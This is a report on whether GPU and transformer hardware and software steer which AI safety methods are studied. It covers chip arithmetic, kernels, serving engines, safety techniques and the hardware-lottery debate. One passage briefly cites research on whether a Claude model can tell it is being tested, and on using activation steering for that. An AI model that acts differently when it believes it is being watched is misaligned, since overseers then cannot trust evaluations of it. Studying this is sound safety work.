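# The hardware lottery: do GPUs and transformers decide which AI safety methods get studied?

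## How GPUs and standard software run a transformer

Large language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Nearly all of these models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Engineers have since adapted the chips, their software and the models to one another, and the combination is now standard in both AI research and products.

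AI safety research, the effort to understand AI systems and keep them from causing harm, mostly uses the same hardware and software. Some of its methods take almost no extra computing time, but others need arithmetic that GPUs do slowly or a kind of access that the software does not offer. If these obstacles steer researchers away from good ideas, safety research has its own case of the "hardware lottery", Sara Hooker's term for an idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is superior. Judging whether this happens takes some knowledge of which calculations GPUs do quickly, and why.

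### The arithmetic inside a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of D numbers, where D is typically several thousand. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input.

Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The attention block multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of each token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. Softmax turns these dot products into proportions that add up to one, which the block uses to take a weighted average of the values. The result is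 softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. A fourth weight matrix maps this result back to the main vector. The MLP multiplies each token's vector by two matrices, which each widen it from D numbers to about 4D. It combines the two results element by element, then uses a third matrix to shrink the outcome back to D numbers.

That makes seven weight matrices per layer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, shows that these matrices account for most of the computation. Running the model requires two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training requires six, because computing gradients adds two more products of the same size for every matrix. With D at 4,096, the seven matrices hold about 268 million weights, so running the model requires roughly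 540 million operations per token in each layer. The products between queries, keys and values grow with the square of the text's length, but in training they require more operations than the weight matrices only when the text is longer than 8D tokens, or about 64,000 tokens for a model with D near 8,000. Softmax, normalisation and the element-by-element steps add very little to the total.

The software can also process many tokens at once. It stacks the vectors of, say, a thousand tokens as the rows of a matrix, which turns a thousand products of a vector and a matrix into one product of two matrices. Many current models also use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many MLPs and sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model skips most of its weights for any given token, but it skips them in whole blocks, and each block it uses is an ordinary dense matrix.

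### Why a GPU does it quickly

The NVIDIA H100, a GPU from 2022, is no longer the newest chip, but its figures are well documented and safety papers still cite them. It has 132 processing units called streaming multiprocessors. According to NVIDIA (2022), each contains 128 general-purpose cores and four tensor cores, for totals of 16,896 and 528. General-purpose cores handle individual numbers, while tensor cores only multiply small dense blocks of numbers.

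Those 528 tensor cores provide most of the chip's speed. Hazy Research (2024), a Stanford laboratory that writes fast GPU code, reports that the H100 can perform 989 trillion half-precision (16-bit) operations a second for matrix multiplication and about 60 trillion for everything else. A program that leaves the tensor cores idle reaches at most about 6% of the chip's speed. The laboratory therefore advises programmers to keep the tensor cores busy.

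The figure of 989 trillion operations per second is for ordinary dense matrices. NVIDIA's data sheet lists twice that, 1,979 trillion, for 16-bit tensor-core work, but *All About Rooflines*, in the textbook How To Scale Your Model, explains that the higher rate applies only to matrices with structured sparsity, a regular pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. The figure of 60 trillion for the general-purpose cores is closer to a rule of thumb. The data sheet gives 67 trillion for 32-bit arithmetic on those cores, while NVIDIA's preliminary 2022 specification gave 120 trillion for 16-bit arithmetic. The tensor cores are therefore somewhere between eight and sixteen times as fast, depending on the precision that the other work needs. Real programs usually reach at most 80 to 85% of an H100's peak, according to the same textbook.

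A GPU's speed depends on how fast numbers reach its cores, as well as how fast the cores do arithmetic. The H100 has a large, comparatively slow main memory and much smaller, faster memories on the chip.

| Memory on an H100 | Size | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| L2 cache, common to the whole chip | 50 MB | about 12 TB/s |
| Memory inside the multiprocessors | 256 KB in each of 132 | about 33 TB/s in total |

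A model with billions of weights fits only in main memory, so fast programs fetch a number once and use it many times. For a matrix product, the standard technique is tiling. The software divides the output matrix into rectangles of, say, 256 by 128 numbers and assigns each rectangle to one multiprocessor. The multiprocessor copies matching strips of the two input matrices into its own memory, a piece at a time, multiplies the pieces on its tensor cores, and adds up the partial results. It uses every number it copies in at least 128 multiplications.

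### Operations per byte

Engineers summarise this with arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a calculation performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. They compare it with the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. For the H100, that is 989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. A calculation with a higher intensity is compute-bound and can in principle keep the tensor cores busy, while one with a lower intensity is memory-bound and leaves the cores waiting for data.

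NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the formula for a product of an M × K matrix and a K × N matrix in 16-bit numbers, each of which takes two bytes:

intensity = 2MNK / 2(MK + KN + MN) = MNK / (MK + KN + MN)

For two square matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this comes to 4,096 / 3, or about 1,365, but it is only about 1 if the right-hand matrix is a single vector. The times below assume that the H100 runs at its peak rates and reads each input once.

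| | Matrix × matrix | Matrix × vector |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 137 billion | 34 million |
| Bytes moved | 101 million | 34 million |
| Operations per byte | 1,365 | about 1 |
| Time for the arithmetic | 139 microseconds | 0.03 microseconds |
| Time for the memory traffic | 30 microseconds | 10 microseconds |
| Share of peak arithmetic, at best | 100% | 0.3% |

The chip can do arithmetic and move data to or from memory at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long an operation takes. The matrix product does the same arithmetic as 4,096 vector products in 139 microseconds. Running those vector products one after another would take about 41 milliseconds, nearly 300 times as long.

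Real models are compute-bound in some uses and memory-bound in others. When the number of tokens in a batch is small compared with D, the intensity of a weight-matrix product is roughly equal to that number, so an H100 needs about 300 tokens at a time to become compute-bound. Training processes thousands at a time, but generating an answer for a single user gives the chip only one vector per step, because each new token depends on the one before it. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) classes most of the matrix work in text generation as memory-bound. Companies that serve models therefore process many users' requests together, so that the chip can read the weights once per step for all of them. This raises the intensity of the weight-matrix products but not of the comparison of queries with keys, since each user's text has its own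 keys and values.

Small operations take more of the running time than their share of the arithmetic suggests. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* lists an intensity of 0.25 for ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero, and less than 10 for layer normalisation. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) reports timings from training BERT, an early transformer, on NVIDIA's V100 chip. Matrix products made up 99.8% of the operations in a layer but only 61% of the running time. The other operations took 39% of the time, nearly all of it spent moving data. Better software has since cut that overhead, so the exact split is out of date, but a method that adds very little arithmetic to a model can still add a noticeable delay.

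The threshold has also risen, from 139 operations per byte on the V100 to about 153 on its successor, the A100, and 295 on the H100. Hazy Research (2025) estimates that the tensor cores on the next generation, the B200, are 2 to 2.5 times faster than the H100's. Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip with a different design, also has a high ratio, about 240. A calculation that uses each number once would be slow on all of these chips, because memory traffic limits any chip that can multiply numbers faster than it can read them.

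### The software above the chip

Most researchers don't deal with tiles or bandwidth directly. They write models in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, where a matrix product is one line of code. The framework runs each operation with a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU. For matrix products, PyTorch calls cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of hand-tuned kernels, which uses a rule to pick the tile size that should run fastest for the shapes of the matrices.

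Even matrix multiplication wastes computation when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into the tiles that the GPU processes. NVIDIA's guide to matrix multiplication describes a matrix that is one column too wide. The extra column adds 0.39% to the useful arithmetic but increases the arithmetic the chip performs by half, because it requires additional tiles that are almost empty. Model designers therefore choose dimensions that divide evenly.

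Writing a fast kernel from scratch is specialist work. Hazy Research found that the H100 reaches only about 63% of its peak without one difficult family of instructions, and the laboratory lost three weeks to a misleading diagram in NVIDIA's documentation of them. Hazy Research's *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026) reports that a few unnecessary synchronisation instructions slowed one of its programs by more than 10%. The problem is worst for unpopular operations, since nobody has spent weeks writing fast kernels for them. Linear attention, a variant that needs less arithmetic on long texts, was for years far slower in practice than ordinary attention. Hazy Research's kernel for one version of it reached 215 trillion operations a second, so at least part of the gap was due to missing software rather than the chip.

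PyTorch's compiler automatically generates kernels for a model, often in Triton, a language that hides most of the GPU's details but lets the programmer control tiles. CUDA C++, NVIDIA's own language, is lower-level than Triton. It gives the programmer control over nearly everything but requires more expertise and more code, as Elshafie notes in a blog post on these layers. Much of a compiler's benefit comes from fusion, which merges successive operations into one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to be written to main memory and read back. Ivanov and colleagues combined fusion with better data layouts and trained a BERT layer 1.3 times faster than general-purpose frameworks did.

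The dense tile is becoming the basic unit at every level. In cuTile, a programming tool from NVIDIA, the programmer describes the calculation for one tile of the output, and the tool handles memory access and calls the tensor cores. ThunderKittens, a toolkit from Hazy Research, supports no dimension smaller than 16, and its developers joke that anyone with smaller matrices may not be doing AI. That is fair for most users, but less so for those whose methods need unstructured sparsity, meaning zeros scattered through a matrix in no regular pattern. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) explains that to skip those zeros, a kernel must fetch the remaining numbers one by one, which breaks the flow of tiles, reduces reuse and usually rules out the tensor cores. It is nearly always faster to multiply the whole matrix, including the zeros.

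Serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang, the top layer, run a finished model for many users at once. Their speed depends on assumptions about what the model will do at each step. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes three of the techniques they use. Continuous batching regroups requests at every step so that new ones can join immediately. CUDA graphs record the whole sequence of kernels for a fixed batch size and replay it without involving the CPU, which requires the same array shapes and memory addresses every time. FlashAttention computes attention tile by tile in one fused kernel and never writes the attention scores to main memory. Any safety tool that reads or changes values inside the model has to work with these techniques or give up some of their speed.

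### What safety methods ask of the machine

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as harmful intent, from a model's activations. A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers computes a single dot product, which takes about 8,000 operations per token, compared with 540 million for one layer of the model. The probe therefore adds very little computation, but it needs serving software that exposes the activations.

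Sparse autoencoders also start from activations. Researchers train a second network to rewrite an activation vector as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the original vector from that list. They hope each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Gao and colleagues put typical list lengths in the millions. With a million features and D at 4,096, the first half of the autoencoder holds about four billion weights, roughly fifteen times as many as the layer it describes. That half is a dense matrix product, which GPUs handle well, but it takes a great deal of memory.

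Circuit analysis looks for the small part of a network that carries out one identifiable task, such as closing a quotation with the right mark. In Gao and colleagues' version, an optimiser searches for the fewest components that can still do the task when all the others are frozen at their average activation. The researchers then disable only those components to see whether the ability disappears. The computation consists of repeatedly running the model and computing gradients through it, with some activations changed partway through. Gao and colleagues ran 256 such searches for each combination of model and task.

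Formal verification tries to prove that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a given range, such as that no tiny change to an image alters its label. Approximate methods compute upper and lower bounds layer by layer, which is again mostly matrix arithmetic. Exact methods split the problem into cases by which neurons are active. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so a better chip would help little.

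Data attribution traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples. Influence functions, one family of methods, estimate how that behaviour would change if the model had been trained without a given example. They need a separate gradient for each example, whereas standard training code keeps only the sum over a batch. They also need an approximation to the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column per weight. A cruder alternative is to retrain the model many times on different subsets of the data.

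Bayesian methods estimate uncertainty by replacing a model's single set of weights with a probability distribution over many possible sets, then measuring how much the plausible models disagree. The exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so a common substitute is to train several models and compare their answers. Ten models take about ten times as much computation as one on any chip, even though each runs at full speed on a GPU.

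## The hardware lottery argument and how it applies to safety

A linear probe adds almost nothing to a GPU's work, while a network with zeros scattered through its weights usually leaves the tensor cores idle. Researchers who want quick results therefore have a reason to prefer the probe. Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that fit with the available hardware has often decided which ideas succeed in computer science. The paper is about AI research in general, and applying its argument to safety takes some extra steps.

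### Hooker's argument

The argument starts from the division of labour between people working on hardware, software and algorithms. The earliest computers did one job each, so their designers planned the program and the machine together. Later, general-purpose processors improved so quickly and predictably that a specialised chip was rarely worth building, since the next ordinary processor would soon catch up with it. A new chip also cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, according to the estimate Hooker cites. Algorithm researchers had no say in any of this, so they took the available machines as given. Hooker considers that rational, but it meant that the three groups had little to do with one another.

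An idea needs hardware, software and algorithms that work together. Hooker cites the "Anna Karenina principle", named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, which says that success requires many conditions at once and that missing any one of them is enough to fail. A good idea that lacks the right tools can look much like a bad one at the time. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he had trouble making its parts precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered several of his ideas about a century later, when they had the electronics to show that the ideas worked. Software can be the missing condition too. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which suit logical rules, and Hooker argues that this helped to keep rule-based AI popular. Neural networks had no convenient language and needed parallel hardware, and their recognition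 took decades.

Hooker expected the problem to get worse. As improvements in general-purpose processors slowed, manufacturers turned to specialized chips. Such a chip is worth making only if demand for it lasts more than about three years, so manufacturers design for established operations, especially matrix multiplication. Each new generation then speeds up methods that rely on those operations and does less for others. Researchers who try something different, such as the capsule networks Hooker discusses, fall further behind colleagues who use the standard operations.

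The process can also reinforce itself, as *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes. A type of model that trains efficiently attracts benchmarks, software and investment, which make it more efficient still, until its popularity looks like proof that it was the right design. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) points out that this concentrates effort on ideas that researchers can pursue immediately, which is how deep learning took off on GPUs, but may also shut out better ideas too early. Its example of an idea that may have been shut out is text diffusion, which generates a passage by repeatedly refining all of it. It isn't easy to tell which ideas the hardware has held back, and this example is debatable, since many text-diffusion models are themselves transformers and process many tokens at once, which suits a GPU.

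Hardware can be slow to adapt even to ideas with strong commercial appeal. By 2020 there was wide agreement that unstructured sparsity, in which zeros are scattered through a network's weights, could compress neural networks. Hooker thought it reasonable to expect that the next few generations of chips or kernels would support it. NVIDIA did add support for a regular pattern of zeros, but scattered zeros were still slow in 2025, as Gao and colleagues explain. Support may take longer still for ideas that only safety researchers want, because they lack that commercial appeal.

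Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether a given idea would have succeeded with different hardware, and that there are few cases to learn from. Hooker also accepts that the danger depends on how much future AI will differ from today's neural networks. If the next breakthroughs come from larger networks and more data, specialised chips are a good bet. *The Giant Hippocampus* is similarly cautious, saying that the lottery affected which designs became cheap and convenient enough to dominate research, but never proved that the alternatives to transformers were better.

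### Three claims that need different evidence

In this report, the "standard stack" means GPUs or similar chips, together with their software, serving engines and transformer models. A method's "fit overhead" is the extra computation and engineering it needs because engineers built the standard stack for something else.

Hooker's definition contains two claims about a winning idea: that it won because it suited the available tools, and that it was not better than its rivals. Applying the definition to safety research adds a third. Each claim could be true while the others are false, though they are easy to confuse.

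The hardware lottery argument predicts that safety methods that fit the standard stack get more work. Counting papers can show whether these methods are more popular but not why, because researchers also prefer methods that give good results. A better test is whether many more researchers take up a method after someone writes a fast kernel for it or adds it to a popular library. If they do, and they already knew how well the method worked, then slow or inconvenient code was probably holding it back.

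Claim (b) is that some neglected methods would outperform the favoured ones if costs were equal. To test this, someone would have to run a neglected method at full cost, on a large enough scale, and compare it with a favoured one. Publication counts can't test it. Even if the neglected method did clearly better, that wouldn't show that researchers had chosen badly, because costs are not equal, and some differences, such as the extra cost of training ten models instead of one, will never go away.

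(c) Safety methods in particular are underexplored for this reason. A method is underexplored if it receives less research effort than the expected value of its results would justify, after allowing for costs. Supporting this claim requires evidence that a promising safety method has a high fit cost, that someone could reduce that cost at a reasonable price, and that the likely results would justify the effort. It also requires ruling out other explanations for the neglect, such as poor early results or a shortage of funding, and comparing safety with other fields, since fit costs could hold back unusual ideas throughout AI. Hooker expects the hardest part to be paying for hardware that has no immediate commercial use. That might affect safety more than most fields, because few customers pay for circuit analysis, but without the comparison this is a conjecture.

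### A worked example with a fixed budget

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of money to spend on a safety problem that a single successful attempt would solve. Method A fits the standard stack, costs 1 unit per attempt, and succeeds 1% of the time. Method B costs 10 units per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

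| Plan | Units per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 | 100 | 63% |
| Method B at its current cost | 10 | 10 | 40% |
| Method B if it cost as little as A | 1 | 100 | over 99% |
| Method B after 20 units of engineering | 2 | 40 | 87% |

B is five times as likely as A to succeed on any one attempt, and if the two cost the same, B would almost certainly solve the problem. The laboratory should still choose A, because 100 cheap attempts with A are more likely to solve the problem than 10 expensive ones with B. Someone who looked only at how much attention each method receives would correctly conclude that B was losing because of its cost, but that wouldn't mean anyone had made a mistake.

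In the last row of the table, spending 20 units once, perhaps on a faster kernel, reduces the cost of B to 2 units per attempt. The remaining 80 units buy 40 attempts and an 87% chance of success. The laboratory is now wrong to neglect B, and its mistake is failing to fund the engineering. Spending up to 60 units on that engineering would be worthwhile, since the remaining 40 would still buy 20 attempts and a 64% chance.

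A laboratory with 100 units gains by paying for the engineering on its own, but smaller groups may not. Suppose four groups have 25 units each. A group that spends all its money on A has a 22% chance of success. If it pays for the engineering alone, it has 5 units left, enough for two attempts at B and a chance of about 10%. Each group therefore chooses A, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If the groups share the engineering cost equally, each pays 5 units and can make ten attempts at B. Each group's chance of success rises to 40%, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 87%. Without someone to organise the shared payment, each group's reasonable choice leaves all of them worse off.

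Something similar happened in machine translation. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Google pulled ahead of academic groups in 2005 with a language model trained on more than a trillion words, using over a thousand processor cores. Universities could not afford to copy it. They narrowed the gap by pooling resources and sharing open-source tools, but Google and other companies kept their lead for several years. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware convincingly won the annual contest for translation into English. The decisive tool was KenLM, an efficient software library for this type of language model, which any laboratory could use. The hardware had become good enough, but researchers had still needed software that used it well.

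KenLM's developers, though, knew that a language model needing fewer resources would be valuable, because Google had already shown that large language models improved translation. With a neglected safety method, nobody knows whether the 5% in the example is right. If the true figure for B is 2.5%, then 40 attempts give about the same chance as A, and the engineering gains nothing. At 1%, the engineering is a clear waste. Finding out the true figure is a small-scale case of Hooker's counterfactual problem, because it requires attempts at B, which take a lot of resources for the same reason that B is neglected.

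The engineering can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. If the 20 units produce nothing, the laboratory can spend its remaining 80 on A and have a 55% chance of success. The gamble is therefore worth taking if the engineering has more than about a 26% chance of working. But engineering can only reduce some costs so far. If B needs so much arithmetic that its cost can't fall below 6 units per attempt, 80 units buy 13 attempts and a 49% chance of success, and A remains the better choice. Exact formal verification is an extreme example, because the number of cases it has to check grows exponentially.

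### The bitter lesson

Many AI researchers would reply that transformers won on merit. They usually cite *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of ever more computation win in the long run. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but the gains stopped, and systems based on search or learning overtook these programs as computing became cheaper. If Sutton is right, a method that can't take advantage of large amounts of computing has a real defect, and its unpopularity is not a matter of luck.

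Sutton's argument, however, concerns how much computation a method can use, while Hooker's concerns which kinds of computation run efficiently on available hardware. In his chess example, Sutton notes that the winning program relied on special hardware as well as software. That program, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to Michael Nielsen's notes in reply to Sutton, it examined about 200 million positions a second on custom-built chess chips. Massive search therefore won on machines designed for it. Similarly, a safety method that runs badly on a GPU might make excellent use of more computation on another chip. The bitter lesson would count against the method only if it gained little from more computation of any kind.

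Nielsen's main complaint is that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Deep Blue also contained about 8,000 features for judging positions, many of them based on expert knowledge. One gave a rook partial credit for an open file when the pawn in its way might soon capture something, and it proved critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules alone, as Sutton would have predicted. Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he admits he has no evidence for this. Timing matters for safety because a method that will win in 2050 is of little use to people who must decide whether a system is safe to release this year. The need for answers now can favour methods that fit current hardware, but it also weakens the claim that researchers should now study whichever method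 will win in the long run.

Hooker also doubts the premise about scale. In the 2020 essay, Hooker cited image-recognition networks in which nearly doubling the number of weights improved accuracy by less than two percentage points, and questioned whether the race for size could last. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker later added that small models such as Llama-3 8B outperform much larger and older ones such as Falcon 180B. But Llama-3 8B is also a dense transformer trained on GPUs, so the comparison shows that better training can make up for size, but not whether other designs would do better on other chips. The argument about hardware does not depend on whether scaling ends.

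Saphra and colleagues agree with Sutton that scale dominates wherever data is plentiful, and with Hooker that new hardware can abruptly change which methods are worth scaling. They recommend writing algorithms for promising hardware before it is widely available, partly because this gives manufacturers a reason to build it.

Sutton also writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. This could be more troubling for safety research than his argument about computation. His advice is about what to build into AI systems, but if what those systems learn is also irredeemably complex, methods that look for a short, readable account of a network will work poorly on any chip, and their neglect would have little to do with GPUs.

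### Cost, merit and the common platform

Economists might object that cost is part of how good a method is, and safety researchers have often agreed. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's programme that he endorsed as reasonable, gives the programme's goal as helpful AI systems that are "competitive with unaligned AGI alternatives". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. The reasoning is that companies and governments may use unsafe systems if safe ones are much more expensive, so a safety method that makes a model ten times slower has partly failed.

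This argument holds for costs that nobody can reduce. It is less convincing when a method is expensive only because nobody has written the software for it, since the expense then reflects past investment more than the method itself. Hazy Research's fast kernel for linear attention is one reason to be wary of judging methods by their current speed. The relevant figure is what a method would cost to run after a reasonable amount of engineering, plus a share of the cost of that engineering.

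One can also argue that a single dominant platform makes research fairer. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, both at Google DeepMind, present this argument and the opposite one in a post on Computer Architecture Today, a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery's computer architecture group, SIGARCH. If everyone uses the same kind of chip, everyone benefits from each improvement to it, and researchers can compare ideas without wondering whether one of them had better hardware. They can also rewrite many problems as matrix multiplications, which lets them immediately use decades of work on compilers and chips. On this view, the sensible policy is to make the winning hardware cheaper and easier to get.

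Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg's opposing case is that the platform gives an equal chance only to ideas that can run on it. Nobody uses a different type of hardware because no software supports it, and nobody writes the software because there are no users. They warn that researchers may not notice what they are missing until they badly need it. As a compromise, they favour keeping the successful chips but making them more general, so that they can run new kinds of algorithm as these appear. They note that GPUs began as graphics chips and became useful for science and AI because NVIDIA made them programmable.

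For safety research, both sides of the post seem right about different comparisons. Two probes that read the same activations compete on equal terms, so if one gets more attention, hardware is a poor explanation. But a probe has an advantage over a network built with unstructured sparsity, because it benefits from the money companies have spent on dense matrix multiplication. Comparisons on the common platform are therefore fair among methods that fit it, but they aren't reliable evidence about methods that don't.

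### Safety methods and the models that companies build

Safety researchers have a reason, which researchers in most fields lack, to care whether their methods fit the standard hardware and software. They aim to make particular systems safe, and companies are building those systems as large neural networks on that stack. Even a perfect method for understanding some other kind of AI would not make these systems safer.

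Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make this reasoning explicit in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach. They treat powerful AI by 2030 as plausible, so they want an "anytime" plan that developers could put into practice quickly whenever the need arose. They therefore concentrate on measures that are easy to add to the current process for building models. They acknowledge that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these would be ready in time. In the budget example, a deadline is a further disadvantage for method B, because engineering that takes five years has no value if the decision comes in three.

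In their plan, Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will continue. They define it broadly, as more computation and data, learning and search, and better algorithms, so a replacement for the transformer could still fall within it. They give three main reasons for expecting it to last: it has a large lead in expertise and investment, its continued progress reduces the incentive to fund rivals, and no mature rival shows similar promise. The first two reasons closely resemble Hooker's account of how a dominant approach becomes entrenched, so one can accept Shah and colleagues' forecast and still believe in the hardware lottery. A strong lottery would make it more likely that companies will keep building much the same models.

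Shah and colleagues also say that if they are wrong and the field shifts to a new paradigm, many of their plans would be inappropriate and they would have to rethink the approach from the beginning. That is a reason to spend something on alternatives as insurance, although it doesn't settle how much.

To work on real models, a safety method must give useful answers about a large transformer, but it needs to be fast or run inside existing serving software only if developers need to use it there. A monitor that checks every token must add very little delay, but an audit that a company performs once before releasing a model could take thousands of times as much computation and still be worthwhile. Being too slow for monitoring is therefore not a good reason for researchers to drop an audit.

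Some preferences for current models have little to do with how well methods fit the hardware. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains why his team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems on which it can check its progress using today's models. Nanda cites work at Anthropic on whether a Claude model can tell that it is being tested. In that work, simple activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, was more effective than complex methods. This preference for steering is based on results, so it would support the lottery explanation only if poor hardware fit had kept the complex methods from being tested fairly.

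The requirement to fit existing models matters less when the proposal is to build different ones. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that GPU-style hardware encourages models that people can't interpret. GPUs move large amounts of data quickly, which makes it practical to train networks in which almost everything connects to everything else. These networks spread each concept over many neurons, so it is hard to tell what any one part does. Seet and colleagues reason that if communication inside the machine were slow, designers would have to use more localised models, with fewer connections and more capable individual units, which would be easier to understand.

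The paper reports no experiments and relies mainly on an analogy with simpler models. A decision tree makes a series of yes-or-no choices that a person can follow, and large collections of such trees often beat neural networks on spreadsheet-like data. Seet and colleagues admit that trees do not match neural networks on images or language, so the analogy is weakest for the systems that worry safety researchers most. They consider a more powerful tree that could choose among many kinds of function at each step, but training it would involve an exponentially growing search, which seems likely to need a lot of computation on any chip. Their example of a working system with slow, local communication is the brain, which is also hard to interpret. They attribute this to the complicated functions that biological neurons compute.

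Seet and colleagues also call it naive to expect companies to accept worse performance for the sake of interpretability alone. They hope localised hardware could succeed by using less energy instead, helped by taxes on power-hungry data centres. They rate computing with tiny molecular machines as the most promising option for energy use and ease of simulation, but it is also the furthest from practical manufacture. Safety researchers can't buy such a machine today, and writing faster kernels wouldn't solve that problem.

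## Historical evidence: neural networks before and after GPUs

Hooker's main example of an idea held back by the wrong hardware is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks became dominant in computer vision only after 2012, when one running on two graphics cards won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The case supports the hardware lottery only to the extent that unsuitable chips caused the delay. Neural networks had also lacked enough data and enough computing power of any kind.

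### Neural networks on the computers of the 1980s and 1990s

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. The standard method, backpropagation, calculates how the error depends on each weight. It starts at the final layer and works backwards, using the chain rule to get each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains. Hooker traces backpropagation to 1963, and its best-known version appeared in 1986. Convolutional networks slide the same small filters across a whole image, so they need far fewer weights. Kunihiko Fukushima published an early design in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation in 1989.

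The central processing units (CPUs) of the time were poorly suited to training neural networks. They ran instructions largely one after another and fetched data through a single channel, which made large matrix products slow. Dean (2019) recalls in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture and Chip Design* that computers around 1990 could train networks only on "small, almost toy-sized problems". Some researchers, including Dean, tried to speed up training with parallel algorithms, but most of the field moved on to other approaches.

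Symbolic AI, the rule-based approach that Lisp and Prolog suited, had much better tools than neural networks did. Most neural network researchers had to use lower-level languages such as C++. According to Hooker, Matlab in 1992 was the first language that clearly suited neural networks, and a good set of software tools began to develop only in the 2000s, with Lush and then Torch.

Some computers were designed specifically for symbolic AI. In the 1980s, Japan's national Fifth Generation project set out to build machines for logic programming. Hooker's view that such tools kept symbolic AI popular is plausible, but Japan chose to build those machines because symbolic AI was already popular.

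Hooker puts the Connection Machine in the same group. The American company Thinking Machines introduced this parallel computer in 1985. It is an awkward example because parallel hardware alone was evidently not enough. One of the people behind the machine recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that researchers did use it for neural networks, but that it was still "thousands of times too slow" to make them work. Thinking Machines went bankrupt after losing its funding from DARPA, the American military's research agency.

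Engineers also built chips specifically for neural networks. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) cites seven works on such hardware from the 1990s alone. *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005) says that dedicated hardware for machine learning "most often ends up in disaster". It was expensive and unreliable, came without software libraries, and was obsolete within a few years. Other laboratories didn't own the same machine, so they couldn't use the results. One of the three researchers had seen or taken part in several of these failures.

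Chips that did the right kind of arithmetic for neural networks existed well before 2012, but they weren't also cheap, widely owned and regularly updated. Graphics cards eventually met all these conditions, because millions of people were paying for better graphics in video games. By 2005 a high-end card cost $200 to $500.

### What researchers got from graphics cards

In *GPU implementation of neural networks*, Oh and Jung (2004) used a graphics card to run a small network that finds text in images. They processed many inputs together as one matrix product, which made the network about 20 times as fast as on a CPU. Converting the data into a form the card could read took nearly 90% of the remaining time. They did not train the network on the card.

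Steinkraus and colleagues trained a two-layer neural network on a GPU to read handwritten digits. They had first ruled out several other methods, including support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour search, because these needed too much access to memory. This is a rare written record of researchers choosing a method because it suited the chip. The gain was small. Their best usable result was 3.3 times as fast as their basic CPU program, and an optimised library from Intel already made the CPU 2.2 times as fast. Another card ran seven times as fast as the basic program, but its 24-bit arithmetic was too imprecise for training and roughly doubled the error rate.

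*High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) rewrote the sliding filters of convolutional networks as ordinary matrix products. With a good matrix library, the new version ran 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the original on a CPU. On a graphics card, it ran 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast. Most of the improvement came from rewriting the calculation, which anyone with a CPU could have done.

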